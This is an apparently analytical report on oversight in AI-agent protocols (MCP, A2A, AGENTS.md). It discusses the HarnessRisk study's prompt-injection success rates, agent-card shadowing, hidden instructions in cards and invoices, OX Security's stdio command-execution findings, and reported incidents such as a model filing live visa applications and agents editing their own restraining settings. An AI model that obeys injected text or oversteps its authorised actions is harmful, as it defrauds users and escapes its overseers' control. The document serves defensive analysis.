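Membership is a more immediate weakness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance when it published the draft, and models from Anthropic and OpenAI had caused the incidents that prompted it. These companies don't object to the Linux Foundation itself. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* names all three as backers of Akrites, which coordinates repairs to open-source software. They may have been wary because Nvidia was running the alliance, in which case its September move to the foundation could help.

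Several other reporting schemes have appeared since. OpenAI published its own framework in September (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website when it should have been filling in a practice form. In response, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and began designing a federal process for doing so (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). CoSAI had published a framework for responding to incidents a year earlier.

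A company could comply with all of these schemes at once, so they duplicate each other more than they compete. But if each scheme defines a near miss differently, nobody can add up the reports or tell whether a type of failure is becoming more common. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) noted on 30 November that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

### What two mergers cost

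Competing standards sometimes merge. OpenTracing and OpenCensus both let developers follow a request as it passed through many programs. CNCF hosted OpenTracing, while OpenCensus came out of Google in 2018. Maintainers of shared software libraries had to pick one, support both, or leave users to add the tracing themselves. In 2019 the two projects agreed to merge into a new one, OpenTelemetry.

The merger succeeded, and OpenTelemetry is now the usual choice for this job. But its tracing specification reached version 1.0 only in February 2021. Until then, developers had two old projects that were due to be retired and a replacement that wasn't finished. The merged team also had to build compatibility layers so that existing code would keep working. CNCF archived OpenTracing in 2022, and OpenCensus closed in 2023, four years after the agreement to merge.

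IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) was much easier to merge. IBM released it in March 2025, a month before Google announced A2A, and both protocols let agents exchange tasks. By August both belonged to the Linux Foundation, and the ACP team agreed to stop developing its protocol and bring its ideas to A2A. IBM moved its own agent platform to A2A and got a seat on the steering committee. Developers who had built on ACP had to rewrite their connections, but the protocol was five months old, so there can't have been many of them.

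ACP's users also lost a simpler design, which worked with ordinary web requests and needed no software development kit. Such a loss is easy to overlook because nobody can tell after a merger which protocol would have held up better over time. Still, the comparison favours merging early. It also suggests that having both protocols in the same foundation helps, though IBM had another reason to give way because many more companies already backed A2A.

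### The case against sharing everything

Security researchers have warned for decades about software monoculture, in which most computers run the same program and one flaw in it exposes them all. Two flaws disclosed in 2014 show that the exposure depends on whether people share an implementation or a design. Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of the web's encryption protocol, so websites that used other implementations were safe from it. POODLE was a flaw in the design of SSL 3.0, an old version of the protocol, so it affected even correct implementations.

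A flaw in the MCP specification could reach every product that follows it, while a flaw in the Python software development kit (SDK) would reach only products that use that SDK. Having several independent SDKs therefore removes some of the risk without requiring a second protocol. AAIF already has some variety of this kind, since its ten listed projects include two gateways, Agent Router and agentgateway, that manage connections between agents and their tools.

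Splitting users among several protocols makes it less likely that everyone is exposed at once, but it doesn't reduce the expected number of users exposed. Suppose each protocol has a 10% chance of revealing a serious flaw in a given year. If everyone uses the same one, there is a 10% chance that everyone is exposed. If ten protocols each serve a tenth of users and fail independently, an average of 10% of users are still exposed each year. It is almost impossible for all ten to fail in the same year, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 65%.

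So concentration does more damage only where harm grows faster than the number of people affected. That is plausible for agents. If one bank's agents fail, its customers can use another bank for a day, but they can't do that if every bank's agents fail together.

Three things could change this result. A shared protocol may attract more reviewers, which would lower its 10% risk. A host application that supports two protocols is exposed to flaws in both, which raises its own risk to 19%. The ten protocols also may not fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers work separately from the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because the programmers had found the same parts of the problem hard.

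Agents also share language models, which may matter more than the protocol. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when agents built on one model have the same blind spots. Adding a second agent to check the first gives little protection, because both can fail on the same input. No protocol would prevent this, since companies with different protocols can still use the same model.

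### What HarnessRisk found

*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare comparison of agent harnesses on the same tasks. A harness is the software around a model that manages its tools, memory and permissions. The study tested three open-source harnesses, OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes, with six models. Four models ran on all three harnesses and two ran only on OpenClaw, for a total of 14 combinations.

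Each of the 128 test cases pairs an ordinary job with an outsider's attempt to misdirect the agent. The researchers ran every case three times per combination, using simulated services. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged whether the agent had finished the job and whether the outsider had succeeded. Its verdicts on the outsider's success matched fixed checks about 90% of the time. The table gives the share of runs in which the outsider succeeded, for the four models that ran everywhere.

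| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| Average | 55% | 33% | 42% |

Of the four models, GLM-5.2 was the safest on Nanobot, and MiniMax M3 was the safest on the other two harnesses. A certificate for the model or harness alone would therefore provide little information about the product a customer runs. On average, the choice of model made a larger difference than the choice of harness. Across the three harnesses, MiniMax M3 averaged 24% and Kimi K2.6 averaged 67%.

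Completing the task didn't mean a run was safe either. On OpenClaw, 59% of runs completed the user's task and also had an unsafe outcome. A conformance test that checks only whether software works with other software would pass all of these runs. Agents that recognized a risk didn't reliably avoid it. MiniMax M3 on OpenClaw explicitly identified a risk in 98% of runs, yet the outsider still succeeded in 31%.

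The researchers divided the cases into six phases of an agent's lifecycle: configuration, adding extensions, routine operation, storing memories, taking consequential actions, and recovering from an incident. Configuration, which includes connections, credentials and policies, had the highest average failure rate on all three harnesses. Their other weaknesses differed. OpenClaw was also weak when adding extensions and taking consequential actions, while Nanobot was relatively weak at protecting its memory. In the recovery cases, agents often recognised contamination but failed to remove it.

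#### Shared descent or a hard problem?

A weakness common to three harnesses may be a sign of monoculture, and there is some shared ancestry, since Nanobot's developers have described it as inspired by OpenClaw. But the harnesses also ran the same four models, so part of the weakness may come from the models. The same researchers also wrote all the cases, so the configuration cases may have been harder than the rest.

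But if inherited code were the main cause, the harnesses should resemble each other in the later phases too, and they don't. The configuration failures also suggest that the problem is hard. The user had asked the agent to change some settings, and the harmful change was one detail within that authorised job, which a tired human administrator might also miss.

A third explanation is that three teams independently chose to let agents edit the settings meant to restrain them, which can include the approval step itself. This seems at least as likely as the other two, and someone could test it by moving the security settings out of the agent's reach and rerunning the same cases. Bai and colleagues did not run such controlled comparisons, and they caution that their results don't isolate the effect of any single design choice. They also didn't vary the protocol, so the study is not evidence for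 or against MCP.

If the cause is a hard problem or a common design choice, a fourth harness would probably have the same weakness, so more variety wouldn't help much. A single rule that agents may not loosen their own limits could help all the harnesses.

### Which functions need a common standard

Organisations that don't know each other need a common standard for any message they must all understand. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that a company running every agent in a system can impose its own controls, but depends on shared infrastructure once its agents deal with strangers on the open internet. Variety is most useful in the parts that carry out a rule, because a backup should not fail for the same reason as the original.

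| Function | What should be common | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | how an agent proves whose it is | who issues the proof |
| Limits on authority | how to state a permission, and a ban on agents loosening their own | how each system enforces it |
| Approval | proof that a person agreed to a particular action | the screen, and which actions need approval |
| Records | the format and minimum contents | where logs are kept and who analyses them |
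| Interruption | the stop command and the required response | backup ways of stopping the agent |

Standards for agent identity are at greater risk of fragmenting. PyPI can't support six ways of checking who is behind an agent, and an agent could evade checks by using the weakest one. Fragmentation is less of a risk for records because OpenTelemetry already exists. The remaining task is to agree on what an agent's log must contain, and SAFE's list of evidence would be a reasonable start.

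Limits face the opposite risk. If the host application, the network and the database all enforce permissions through the same code, one bug removes all three barriers. A company is better off with separate mechanisms that read the same statement of what the agent may do. Likewise, if a company uses a second model to screen actions before they reach a person for approval, that model should come from a different family than the agent's.

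Interrupting an agent requires a common stop command and several independent ways to carry it out. The agent's own software may have failed, so the security team should also be able to cancel its credentials or cut its network connection. Few bodies are working on interruption, so there is little existing work to merge, and a common command would be easier to agree on now than after several companies have shipped their own.

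## What oversight the specifications require

MCP and A2A already have ways to identify an agent, ask a person a question and cancel a job, so most proposals for better oversight could build on existing features. Most of these features are optional, though. The current version of MCP, released on 28 July 2026, still only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call. Its text includes the phrases "consent" and "human in the loop", so someone who searches for them could easily conclude that MCP is stricter than it is.

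### How to read a rule

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification gives MUST, SHOULD and MAY their special meanings only where they appear in capitals. A draft of its opening page, from two weeks before the July release, includes the principle that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but "must" is in lower case and so does not carry its special meaning. The previous November's version, Model Context Protocol (2025), had the same principle of user consent. The draft also acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and says that developers SHOULD build consent into their applications.

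BCP 14, the internet standards document that defines the capitalised words, leaves a lower-case "must" with its ordinary English meaning, and a rule can be binding without capitals. A lawyer could therefore argue that a host application that never asks for consent breaks the specification. But MCP's page on tools covers the same point with a capitalised SHOULD, and developers will reasonably treat that more precise wording as the rule.

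A few questions help with any other rule:

- Whom does it bind? MCP requires servers to control access to their tools, but only recommends that clients ask the user before a sensitive operation.
- What switches it on? MCP's authorisation page contains dozens of MUSTs, which apply only if a developer has chosen to support authorisation.
- Can the other side notice a breach? If a client leaves out the protocol version, the server must reject the request, so the mistake shows up at once. A server can't see that an approval screen is missing.
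- Is it in the core protocol or in an extension? An extension works only if both sides opt in.

### What a message can carry

A protocol can guarantee only so much because it defines messages. The definitive version of MCP is a schema, a formal description of the fields in each message, so it can require a field to be present but can't ensure that a person pays attention.

When a server asks the user to confirm a deletion, the reply contains "accept", "decline" or "cancel". The server receives the same "accept" whether the user read the question, clicked without reading it, or never saw it because the host application answered automatically.

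A protocol can carry a request for approval and the user's answer, the agent's credentials, a label that links one call to others, and a signal to stop. The receiving program can refuse to act if required information is missing. If a tool needs the user's confirmation and the host application hasn't declared that it can put questions to users, MCP requires the server to return an error. A server owner can therefore require approval for a particular tool, even though MCP doesn't require it for tools in general.

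The host application controls everything that happens before a message leaves it. Only the host can hold back a call the model has chosen, show it to someone, or end the agent's loop.

AGENTS.md has no messages and no required fields. A team can write "ask before deleting anything" or "never touch the production database" in the file, along with similar instructions about keeping records or stopping. These are only instructions, and the model may not follow them, as Anthropic's reruns of its break-in showed. The file offers nothing for identity, because it can't show anyone else whose agent is acting.

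### Identity

An MCP client should include its name and version in every request, and a server should do the same in every result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), these details are "self-reported by the sender and are not verified by the protocol". A malicious program can therefore call itself Claude or ChatGPT without failing any technical check. The details are meant for display and debugging, and developers should not base security decisions on them.

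Better evidence comes from authorisation, MCP's login system for servers on the internet. The host application obtains an access token, a string of characters showing that a login service has granted it access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this system optional. A server that uses it must check that each token is valid and that the login service issued it for that server. This stops someone from using a token meant for a calendar server to access a bank's server.

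A token can identify the user's account and the application that requested access, but it doesn't show whether a person clicked a button in the application or an agent acted on its own, or which of the person's agents acted. Under MCP's rules, programs on the user's machine should not use this system. They take their credentials from their environment, so a local server may act with whatever access the user has.

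The July release came with an official extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, for companies that want more control. According to Descope, the extension lets a company's own identity system determine which applications can reach which servers, and on behalf of which employees. A security team can set those permissions in one place if the application and the server both support the extension.

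In A2A, identity depends on the agent card. A signed card lets another agent confirm which web domain the card came from, according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026). Version 1.0 also covers how to verify these signatures. The card's contents are first put into a standard order so both sides check the same text.

Signing agent cards is optional, and the Agentic AI Foundation warns developers that "an unsigned agent card is a suggestion". In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so work meant for the real agent goes to the fake one. Another attack hides instructions in the card's descriptions for the model that reads them. A signature prevents shadowing if the receiving software checks it against the right domain, but it doesn't protect against hostile text written by the domain's real owner.

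An early edition of the A2A Protocol specification, from May 2025, required an agent's server to authenticate every incoming request according to the requirements in the agent's card. The strength of that check therefore depended on what the agent's owner chose to declare.

### Limits on authority

MCP's page on tools requires servers to "implement proper access controls", validate all inputs and limit how often clients call a tool. These are MUSTs, but the page doesn't define "proper" or set a specific call limit. MCP's only standard access control is its optional login system, so two servers with very different protection can both comply.

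The login system expresses permissions as scopes, which are labels such as `files:read`. The server decides what each scope covers, and clients should request only the scopes they need. If an agent tries something its token doesn't allow, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. A client acting for a user should then request that scope along with the ones it already has, so that it doesn't lose them.

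This procedure is convenient, but it leads agents to accumulate permissions. An agent that starts with read access will normally respond to a refusal by requesting write access, and nothing in the procedure revokes the extra permission when the job is done. The login service can ask the user before it grants the new scope. This is one of the best opportunities for oversight in the design, but MCP does not cover how the login service works.

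MCP has no standard field for a spending limit, but a server's owner can build a limit into a tool. Each tool's definition specifies the inputs it accepts and can set a maximum for a number. Since servers must validate inputs, a payment tool with a maximum of $2,000 would have to reject a call for more. The maximum applies to each call separately, so an agent could still spend more than $2,000 in total by making three smaller payments, unless the server also kept a running total.

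The July version gives companies another place to enforce limits. When a client calls a server over the internet, it must now put the tool's name in a header, the part of a web request that intermediate systems can read without opening the message. The server can also have the client copy chosen inputs into headers. These can carry whole numbers but not decimals, so a payment tool would have to state the amount in cents. A company's gateway could then block large payments even if both the host application and the payment server had failed to. Calls to a server running on the employee's own computer would bypass the gateway.

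A2A leaves more to each developer. SecureW2's *A2A Protocol Security* notes that the protocol has no authorisation framework of its own, so each developer decides which agents can use which skills, what data they can read and what actions they can trigger. SecureW2 sells authentication products and so has an interest in pointing out the gap, but its recommendation to tie each token to particular skills is sensible. A2A does have one firm rule for extensions, which AGNTCY quotes: they may not offer a way around an agent's main security controls.

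### Approval

The Model Context Protocol specification says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop with the ability to deny" a tool call. It also recommends that applications show which tools the model can use, signal when it uses one, and ask the user to confirm operations. Clients should show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, so that private data doesn't leak unnoticed. All of these are worded as SHOULD, which makes them recommendations. The specification lets developers decide which operations count as sensitive and requires no particular form of user interaction.

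The rules become stricter when the server does the asking. MCP calls this elicitation. A server may ask the user for information partway through a call, and a client that supports the feature has firm duties. Under Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), it must:

- make clear which server is asking
- offer clear ways to decline and to cancel
- let the user review and change a form before sending it
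- show the address of any outside web page, and get the user's consent before opening it.

The page is not entirely consistent, because its security section, near the end, only recommends that clients build in approval controls and let users decline "at any time". A developer who prefers the weaker wording can cite that section. Because a leftover SHOULD can weaken a new MUST, anyone who proposes new wording for an oversight rule should search the whole document for other sentences on the same point.

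Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the question and answer pass through the host application. In URL mode, the server sends the user to a web page that the host application can't read. Servers must use URL mode for passwords, payment credentials and similar secrets.

URL mode also partly solves the problem of the unverifiable "accept". A bank can ask for the customer's usual login on its own page to check that the person approving the payment is the account holder, so it doesn't have to trust the host application to report the answer accurately. This doesn't prove that a person was there, because an agent that controls the user's browser might fill in the page itself. A code sent to the customer's phone would make that harder.

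MCP also lets a server attach hints, called annotations, to each tool. One hint marks a tool as read-only and another marks it as destructive. A tool with no hints counts as potentially destructive. But clients must treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and no rule requires a client to ask the user before it runs a destructive tool.

In A2A version 1.0, an agent can pause a task and ask for authorisation. AGNTCY gives the example of an agent that stops before restarting a production payments system. The request goes back to whoever sent the task, which is often another agent. In that case, a person sees the request only if the calling agent is built to pass it on.

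### Records

MCP recommends that clients log tool use "for audit purposes", but a company could follow every MUST on the tools page and still have no record of what its agents did. The page has no matching rule for servers, and it doesn't specify what a log should contain, how long to keep it or who may read it.

The July version makes separate logs easier to combine. It reserves three fields for trace context, the labels that OpenTelemetry uses to follow a request. If the host application, a gateway and a server all record the same label, an investigator can match up their logs, but the labels alone don't show who approved what. The fields are optional, but their contents must follow a standard format when present.

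An A2A task is a better starting point for a record because each one has an identifier, a state, a history and a set of outputs, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains in its guide to version 1.0. The history covers what the two agents exchanged. The receiving agent's actions between those exchanges can remain private, because A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes "opaque execution" among its principles. If a supplier's agent deletes the wrong file during a task, the customer's copy of the history may show only that the task finished.

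### Interruption

An agent that uses MCP runs inside the host application. If that application stops asking the model for its next action, the agent stops without any protocol support. Stopping work that a server has already begun is harder.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a client cancels a call over the internet by closing the connection, and the server must treat that as a cancellation. The server should then stop work, but it may ignore the cancellation if the work has finished or if "the request cannot be cancelled". Some exception is unavoidable because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. But the server's owner decides what can't be cancelled, and doesn't have to tell the user in advance.

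The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has different rules for long jobs. Its Tasks extension lets a server return a reference number instead of keeping the client waiting, and the client can later use that number to check progress, answer questions or ask for cancellation. Under MCP's *Tasks*, a June 2026 draft of the extension's rules, the server must acknowledge a request to cancel but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". MCP's guide to the extension, current in November, keeps this rule but adds that servers should honour cancellations when possible.

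The draft also allows a client to delete all its data about a task as soon as it has requested cancellation, without checking whether the work has stopped. An application could then show the user "cancelled" while the server continued the task. A well-designed application would keep checking until the server reported a final state, and would notify the user if the task had finished anyway.

Being able to stop an agent matters more in A2A because the other agent runs on another company's machines, where the customer can't end its loop directly. A2A has a Cancel Task operation, but it also has a standard error for tasks that an agent can't cancel. The operation covers one task at one agent, so if that agent has passed part of the work to somebody else, the customer may not know whom to contact.

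| Function | MCP, July 2026 version | A2A 1.0 | AGENTS.md |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Names are unverified. Login is OPTIONAL, and servers that use it MUST check tokens | Agent cards can carry signatures | Nothing |
| Limits on authority | Servers MUST control access. Clients SHOULD request minimal permissions. No standard spending limit | Left to each developer | Written instructions |
| Approval | A person SHOULD be able to refuse. Servers MAY ask questions during a call | An agent can pause and ask for authorisation | Written instructions |
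| Records | Clients SHOULD log tool use | Tasks have an identifier and history, but an agent's inner steps can stay hidden | Written instructions |
| Interruption | Servers SHOULD stop cancelled work, and MAY ignore requests they can't cancel | A cancel operation, which an agent can refuse | Written instructions |

### What the July revision changed

MCP's maintainers redesigned the protocol in July so that servers no longer have to remember earlier requests. The revision added some features that help with oversight and removed or demoted others. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists most of them.

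| Feature | Change | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the user during a call | New method | A server can pause a call without holding a connection open |
| Tool name in a header | Added | A company's gateway can filter and log calls more easily |
| Trace context | Documented | Different companies' logs are easier to match |
| Tasks | Moved to an extension | Approval steps in long jobs need support from both sides |
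| List of running tasks | Removed | A client that loses a task's number can't look it up |
| Sessions | Removed | A server can't assume that two calls on one connection belong together |
| Logging | Deprecated | Servers should send diagnostic messages elsewhere |
| Roots | Deprecated | Clients lose a standard way to tell servers which folders to work in |
| Sampling | Deprecated | Servers should contact language models directly |

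Deprecated features still work. The maintainers have promised to keep each one for at least twelve months but advise developers not to build on them.

The loss of Logging matters less than the name suggests, because the feature sent a server's diagnostic messages to the client, which helped with fixing bugs but was never an audit trail. OpenTelemetry is a better tool for the job. Roots was also weak protection, because it sent a server its boundaries but didn't enforce them.

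Sampling allowed a server to request text from the user's language model through the host application, which could show the request to the user or block it. Under the new advice, a server that needs a model should call a model provider's interface directly. This is simpler, and few people may miss sampling, but the host application can't supervise requests that don't pass through it.

Removing the task list matters most in an emergency. A security team that wants to stop all of an agent's work on a server can no longer use MCP to list what is running there. The team needs each job's reference number, which clients should save but don't have to. It could still revoke the agent's credentials, but that may not stop jobs already started.

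MCP servers could already ask users questions during a call under the old design. The TinyFish newsletter's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* therefore gives the revision too much credit when it calls the new method for asking questions MCP's first native way to stop in the middle of an action. The new method works for services spread across many machines, which makes it practical for more companies, but the redesign also makes several safeguards depend on optional parts. In Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes*, Rafael Granados praises the extensions framework for keeping MCP's core small and focused. A small core is easier to implement correctly, but an approval step that is part of an extension will be missing from any product whose developer didn't add it.

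### Newer projects that could fill the gaps

The Agent Name Service (ANS) is designed to verify an agent's identity. It is modelled on the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. An agent's owner registers a name, and a registry ties that name to a cryptographic certificate. Anyone dealing with the agent can look up the name and check the certificate before trusting it. Security researchers including Ken Huang and Vineeth Sai Narajala published the design through OWASP in 2025, and the domain registrar GoDaddy has been building a working version. The IETF draft is still a proposal, so ANS is some way from being a standard that a bank could require. ANS would help establish which company runs an agent, but confirming that a particular customer had authorised the agent would require a separate check.

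TRACE is meant to fill a gap in both protocols by providing evidence of what ran. Companies write their own logs, and a company under investigation may have lost some entries or have reasons to change them. Evidence is much more useful to outsiders if they can check it without trusting the company that produced it. MCP does not require evidence that can be checked this way.

OpenSandbox, Alibaba's project for running agents' code in isolation, is a working program, but it joined AAIF only in October 2026. Isolation is a stronger limit than a written instruction because the code can't reach a database that the environment doesn't connect to, whatever the model outputs. Isolation needs correct settings, as Anthropic's break-ins showed. It also does little to prevent harm through a permitted tool, since even a perfectly isolated agent with a valid token for the company's bank account can pay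 the wrong person.

### Paying an invoice

An office manager asks an agent to pay a supplier's $4,800 invoice. The agent's host application uses MCP to reach the office mailbox and the company's bank, and A2A to reach the supplier's billing agent.

1. The manager connects the host application to the bank. MCP would let the bank's server work without a login, but this bank requires one. Its server must therefore check that every token is valid and meant for the bank. The host application should ask only for the permissions it needs.
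2. The agent finds the invoice in the mailbox and reads the account number. Neither protocol obliges anyone to check that the supplier really sent it. A fraudster could have changed the number, or added hidden text telling the model to treat the invoice as urgent.
3. The agent asks the supplier's billing agent to confirm the account number. If the supplier has signed its agent card, the host application can check the domain. An unsigned card is also allowed, and a copied one could direct the question to the fraudster, who would happily confirm the number.
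4. The model chooses a tool called `pay_invoice` and fills in the amount and account. The host application should show these details to the manager and wait for a yes. If it sends the payment without asking, it still follows MCP.
5. The bank's server receives the call and must validate the inputs. It would have to refuse the payment if the tool's definition set a maximum of $2,000. No rule obliges the bank to set a maximum.
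6. The bank may now pause the call and send the manager to a confirmation page. If it does, the host application must show the page's address, get the manager's consent before opening it and offer a way to decline. The manager must enter any payment credentials there, not in the chat.
7. The manager confirms, and the host application sends the original call again with the answer attached. The bank makes the payment.
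8. The manager notices that the account number is wrong and presses stop. If the call is still running, the host application closes the connection and the bank must treat this as a cancellation. The bank should stop, unless it considers the payment impossible to cancel. If it is handling the payment as a task, it only has to acknowledge the request.
9. The company investigates. The host application should have logged the call, but MCP doesn't oblige it to. Banking law will have made the bank keep a record of the transfer, which may not show whether a person or an agent chose the account.

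The firm rules in this example apply mostly to the bank, many of them only because it chose to require a login and ask for confirmation. Banks have strong reasons to do both, including fraud losses and regulators. A small company whose accounting software can also release payments faces fewer of these pressures, and could offer an MCP server with no login, payment limit or confirmation page. It would still have to meet MCP's loosely worded requirement for access controls.

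Another risk at step 7 is that the connection breaks just after the bank has paid but before the host application receives confirmation. Until July, a client could reconnect and retrieve the missing reply. The maintainers removed that feature, so the client must now send the call again as a new request. If the server treats the second call as a new instruction, it will pay the $4,800 twice. The bank could also mistake the broken connection for a cancellation.

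Engineers call an action idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. TinyFish quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency saying that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP". A server can mark a tool as safe to repeat, but that is another hint. A competent bank would solve the problem by accepting each invoice number only once. Even so, the person approved one payment, and the records could show an approval for both.

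### Should approval stay with the host application?

MCP's designers have good reasons for not making approval a firm rule. The March post on tool annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets out most of them. One is that a malicious server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. When the project first discussed these annotations, its co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. The maintainers compromised by letting each client decide how much weight to give an annotation.

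Another reason is that risk depends on the combination of tools. The programmer Simon Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private data, encounters text from strangers and can send information out. A tool that searches email is fairly safe alone, but becomes dangerous when combined with a web browser and a tool that posts messages. Researchers have demonstrated an attack that exploited such a combination, using a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that ran code. The host application has access to the full list of tools in the session, but the calendar server does not.

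The post also argues that hard guarantees belong in network controls and isolation, not in hints. It reports that, among MCP's users, developers of autonomous agents regard confirmation prompts as friction and prefer isolation, while large companies want more detailed warnings than MCP currently offers.

These points make a convincing case for letting the host application decide when to ask the user, but a less convincing one for letting it have no way of asking at all. In elicitation, MCP already states that clients MUST give users a clear way to decline, even though servers can't verify that either. So MCP's inability to enforce a rule doesn't explain why the user's ability to refuse a tool call remains a SHOULD.

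Host applications also vary widely. The March post acknowledges that most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. At that time, no client showed a tool's hints in its approval prompts. About 17% of users used GitHub's read-only mode, the closest thing to a filter based on such hints. In the *HarnessRisk* tests, the same model was much easier to misdirect on some harnesses than on others. Those harnesses differed in many ways besides approval, but the gap shows how much a user's safety can depend on software that the protocol barely constrains.

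Some security specialists think the July revision increased this dependence. Maxim Zavodchik, who directs threat research at the internet company Akamai, told SecurityWeek that critical security boundaries are now "entirely dependent on how developers implement them". He was speaking about security in general, but his comment applies equally to approval. One new danger is that an attacker can start a resource-intensive job on a server and disconnect immediately. Akamai sells protection against such attacks. SecurityWeek also reports that the revision removed some older risks in the protocol itself.

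Incentives are also a problem, because the maker of a host application benefits when its product feels quick, while the user or the bank bears most of the loss from a wrong payment. Competition may correct this if customers learn which developers are careless. In the meantime, a firm rule would protect a careful developer from losing business to one who removes the prompts.

Requiring human approval for every tool call would be a mistake, though. An agent may make hundreds of calls in an hour, and a person asked to approve them all will soon stop reading them. Some agents run overnight with nobody present. Developers would probably ignore a rule that broke such products, and they would then take the word MUST less seriously in the rest of the specification.

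A narrower rule for payments, deletions and similar actions would avoid most of this trouble, but the host application would need a way to recognise those actions. At present it has only the tool's name, description and a few hints, all supplied by the server. Treating every unlabelled tool as destructive would be safe, but it would bring back the excessive prompts because many servers still don't label their tools. The designers' objection therefore applies most strongly to this narrower kind of rule, which would otherwise be the easiest to defend.

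The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a group working on this problem, led by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. The group's *Tool Annotations Charter* identifies six proposals to change the hints, and the four on its initial agenda were still drafts. One would add a check before a tool runs, and another would label sensitive data. The charter lists how the hints relate to human approval as an open question. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification.

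## What happened when safety called for changing the design

In 2025, MCP's maintainers adopted a new way for applications to identify themselves to login services, less than five months after two engineers proposed it. In 2026, a security company asked for limits on how MCP's official code starts programs on a user's own machine, but the result was a change to the written security guidance. Both cases involve attackers, so they concern security more than safety. They are still useful evidence of which protective changes succeed in a protocol that a foundation now hosts.

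### How MCP starts a local program

A local MCP server runs on the user's own machine. The host application starts it as an ordinary program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output, a method called stdio. The host application's settings name the program to start. According to Cantina, a security firm, the official code kits take that name and start the program.

The kits don't check that the program is an MCP server before running it. If it isn't, the connection fails and the developer sees an error, but the program has already run. Anyone who can change the settings can therefore run a program of their choice, often with the same access as the host application.

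This is no problem on a laptop whose owner wrote the settings. Four researchers at OX Security looked for products in which somebody else could change them. They found web applications that accepted settings from outsiders, and coding programs in which hostile text could mislead the model into editing the program's settings. They also found that most public directories of MCP servers would list a new server without reviewing its security.

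| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | OX begins its research |
| 9 December 2025 | Anthropic donates MCP to AAIF |
| 7 January 2026 | OX reports the problem to Anthropic |
| about 16 January 2026 | Anthropic's security guidance now recommends caution with stdio |
| 15 April 2026 | OX publishes |
| 28 July 2026 | A new version of MCP leaves local launching as it was |

### How large was the exposure?

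OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* bases its server estimate on a much smaller count. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the researchers found about 7,000 servers on public internet addresses with stdio active and extrapolated from that count. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, gives the exact count as 7,374, so the estimate of up to 200,000 is about 27 times what OX found.

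The download figure appears to be the sum of three counts that flyingpenguin lists: 73 million for MCP's Python kit, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, or 152 million in total. LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the Python kit, so a single installation can count twice. Many of the downloads will also have gone to people whose settings no outsider can reach.

OX's direct tests are better evidence. The researchers ran commands on six live services with paying customers, and 9 of 11 directories accepted their harmless test server. OX's announcement lists ten vulnerable products, nine of them with critical flaws, and marks three as patched. VentureBeat reports that the Cloud Security Alliance separately confirmed the findings.

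OX sells security products, and its announcement also advertised new features that detect this problem in customers' code, which is a good reason to be wary of the headline numbers. But several vendors patched their products, so they evidently accepted that those particular holes were real.

### "Expected" behaviour

Anthropic told OX that starting programs this way is "an explicit part of how stdio MCP servers work" and that it considered the design a secure default. According to OX, Anthropic also said that developers are responsible for checking inputs. OX is the main public source for these answers. VentureBeat writes that Anthropic's only word on the record was "expected" and that the company did not respond to a request for comment.

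Other companies gave OX similar answers. The makers of LangChain, a popular kit for building agents, said that application authors must check inputs from untrusted sources. FastMCP's makers said they did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. Google called it a known issue in its Gemini coding tool and planned no fix in the near term, while Cursor pointed out that a user has to accept any change to the settings. CSO Online's *RCE by design* reports that Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and GitHub Copilot also called the behaviour intended or declined to fix it.

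Flyingpenguin, which also promotes its author's own security tool, says such uniform answers suggest that nobody was thinking very hard. They could also mean the answer is right, or that all these companies would rather not do the work.

### Would OX's remedies have worked?

OX asked Anthropic for four changes:

- start only programs declared in a fixed manifest, instead of any command in the settings
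- block high-risk programs by default
- make developers switch on a "dangerous mode" before the launch settings can include variable input
- have directories require a security manifest signed by a developer whose identity they have verified.

A single change of this kind in the official kits would have reached each product only when its developer updated the kit, and some products would have stopped working. OX was therefore too optimistic in claiming that the change would instantly protect every product built on the kits.

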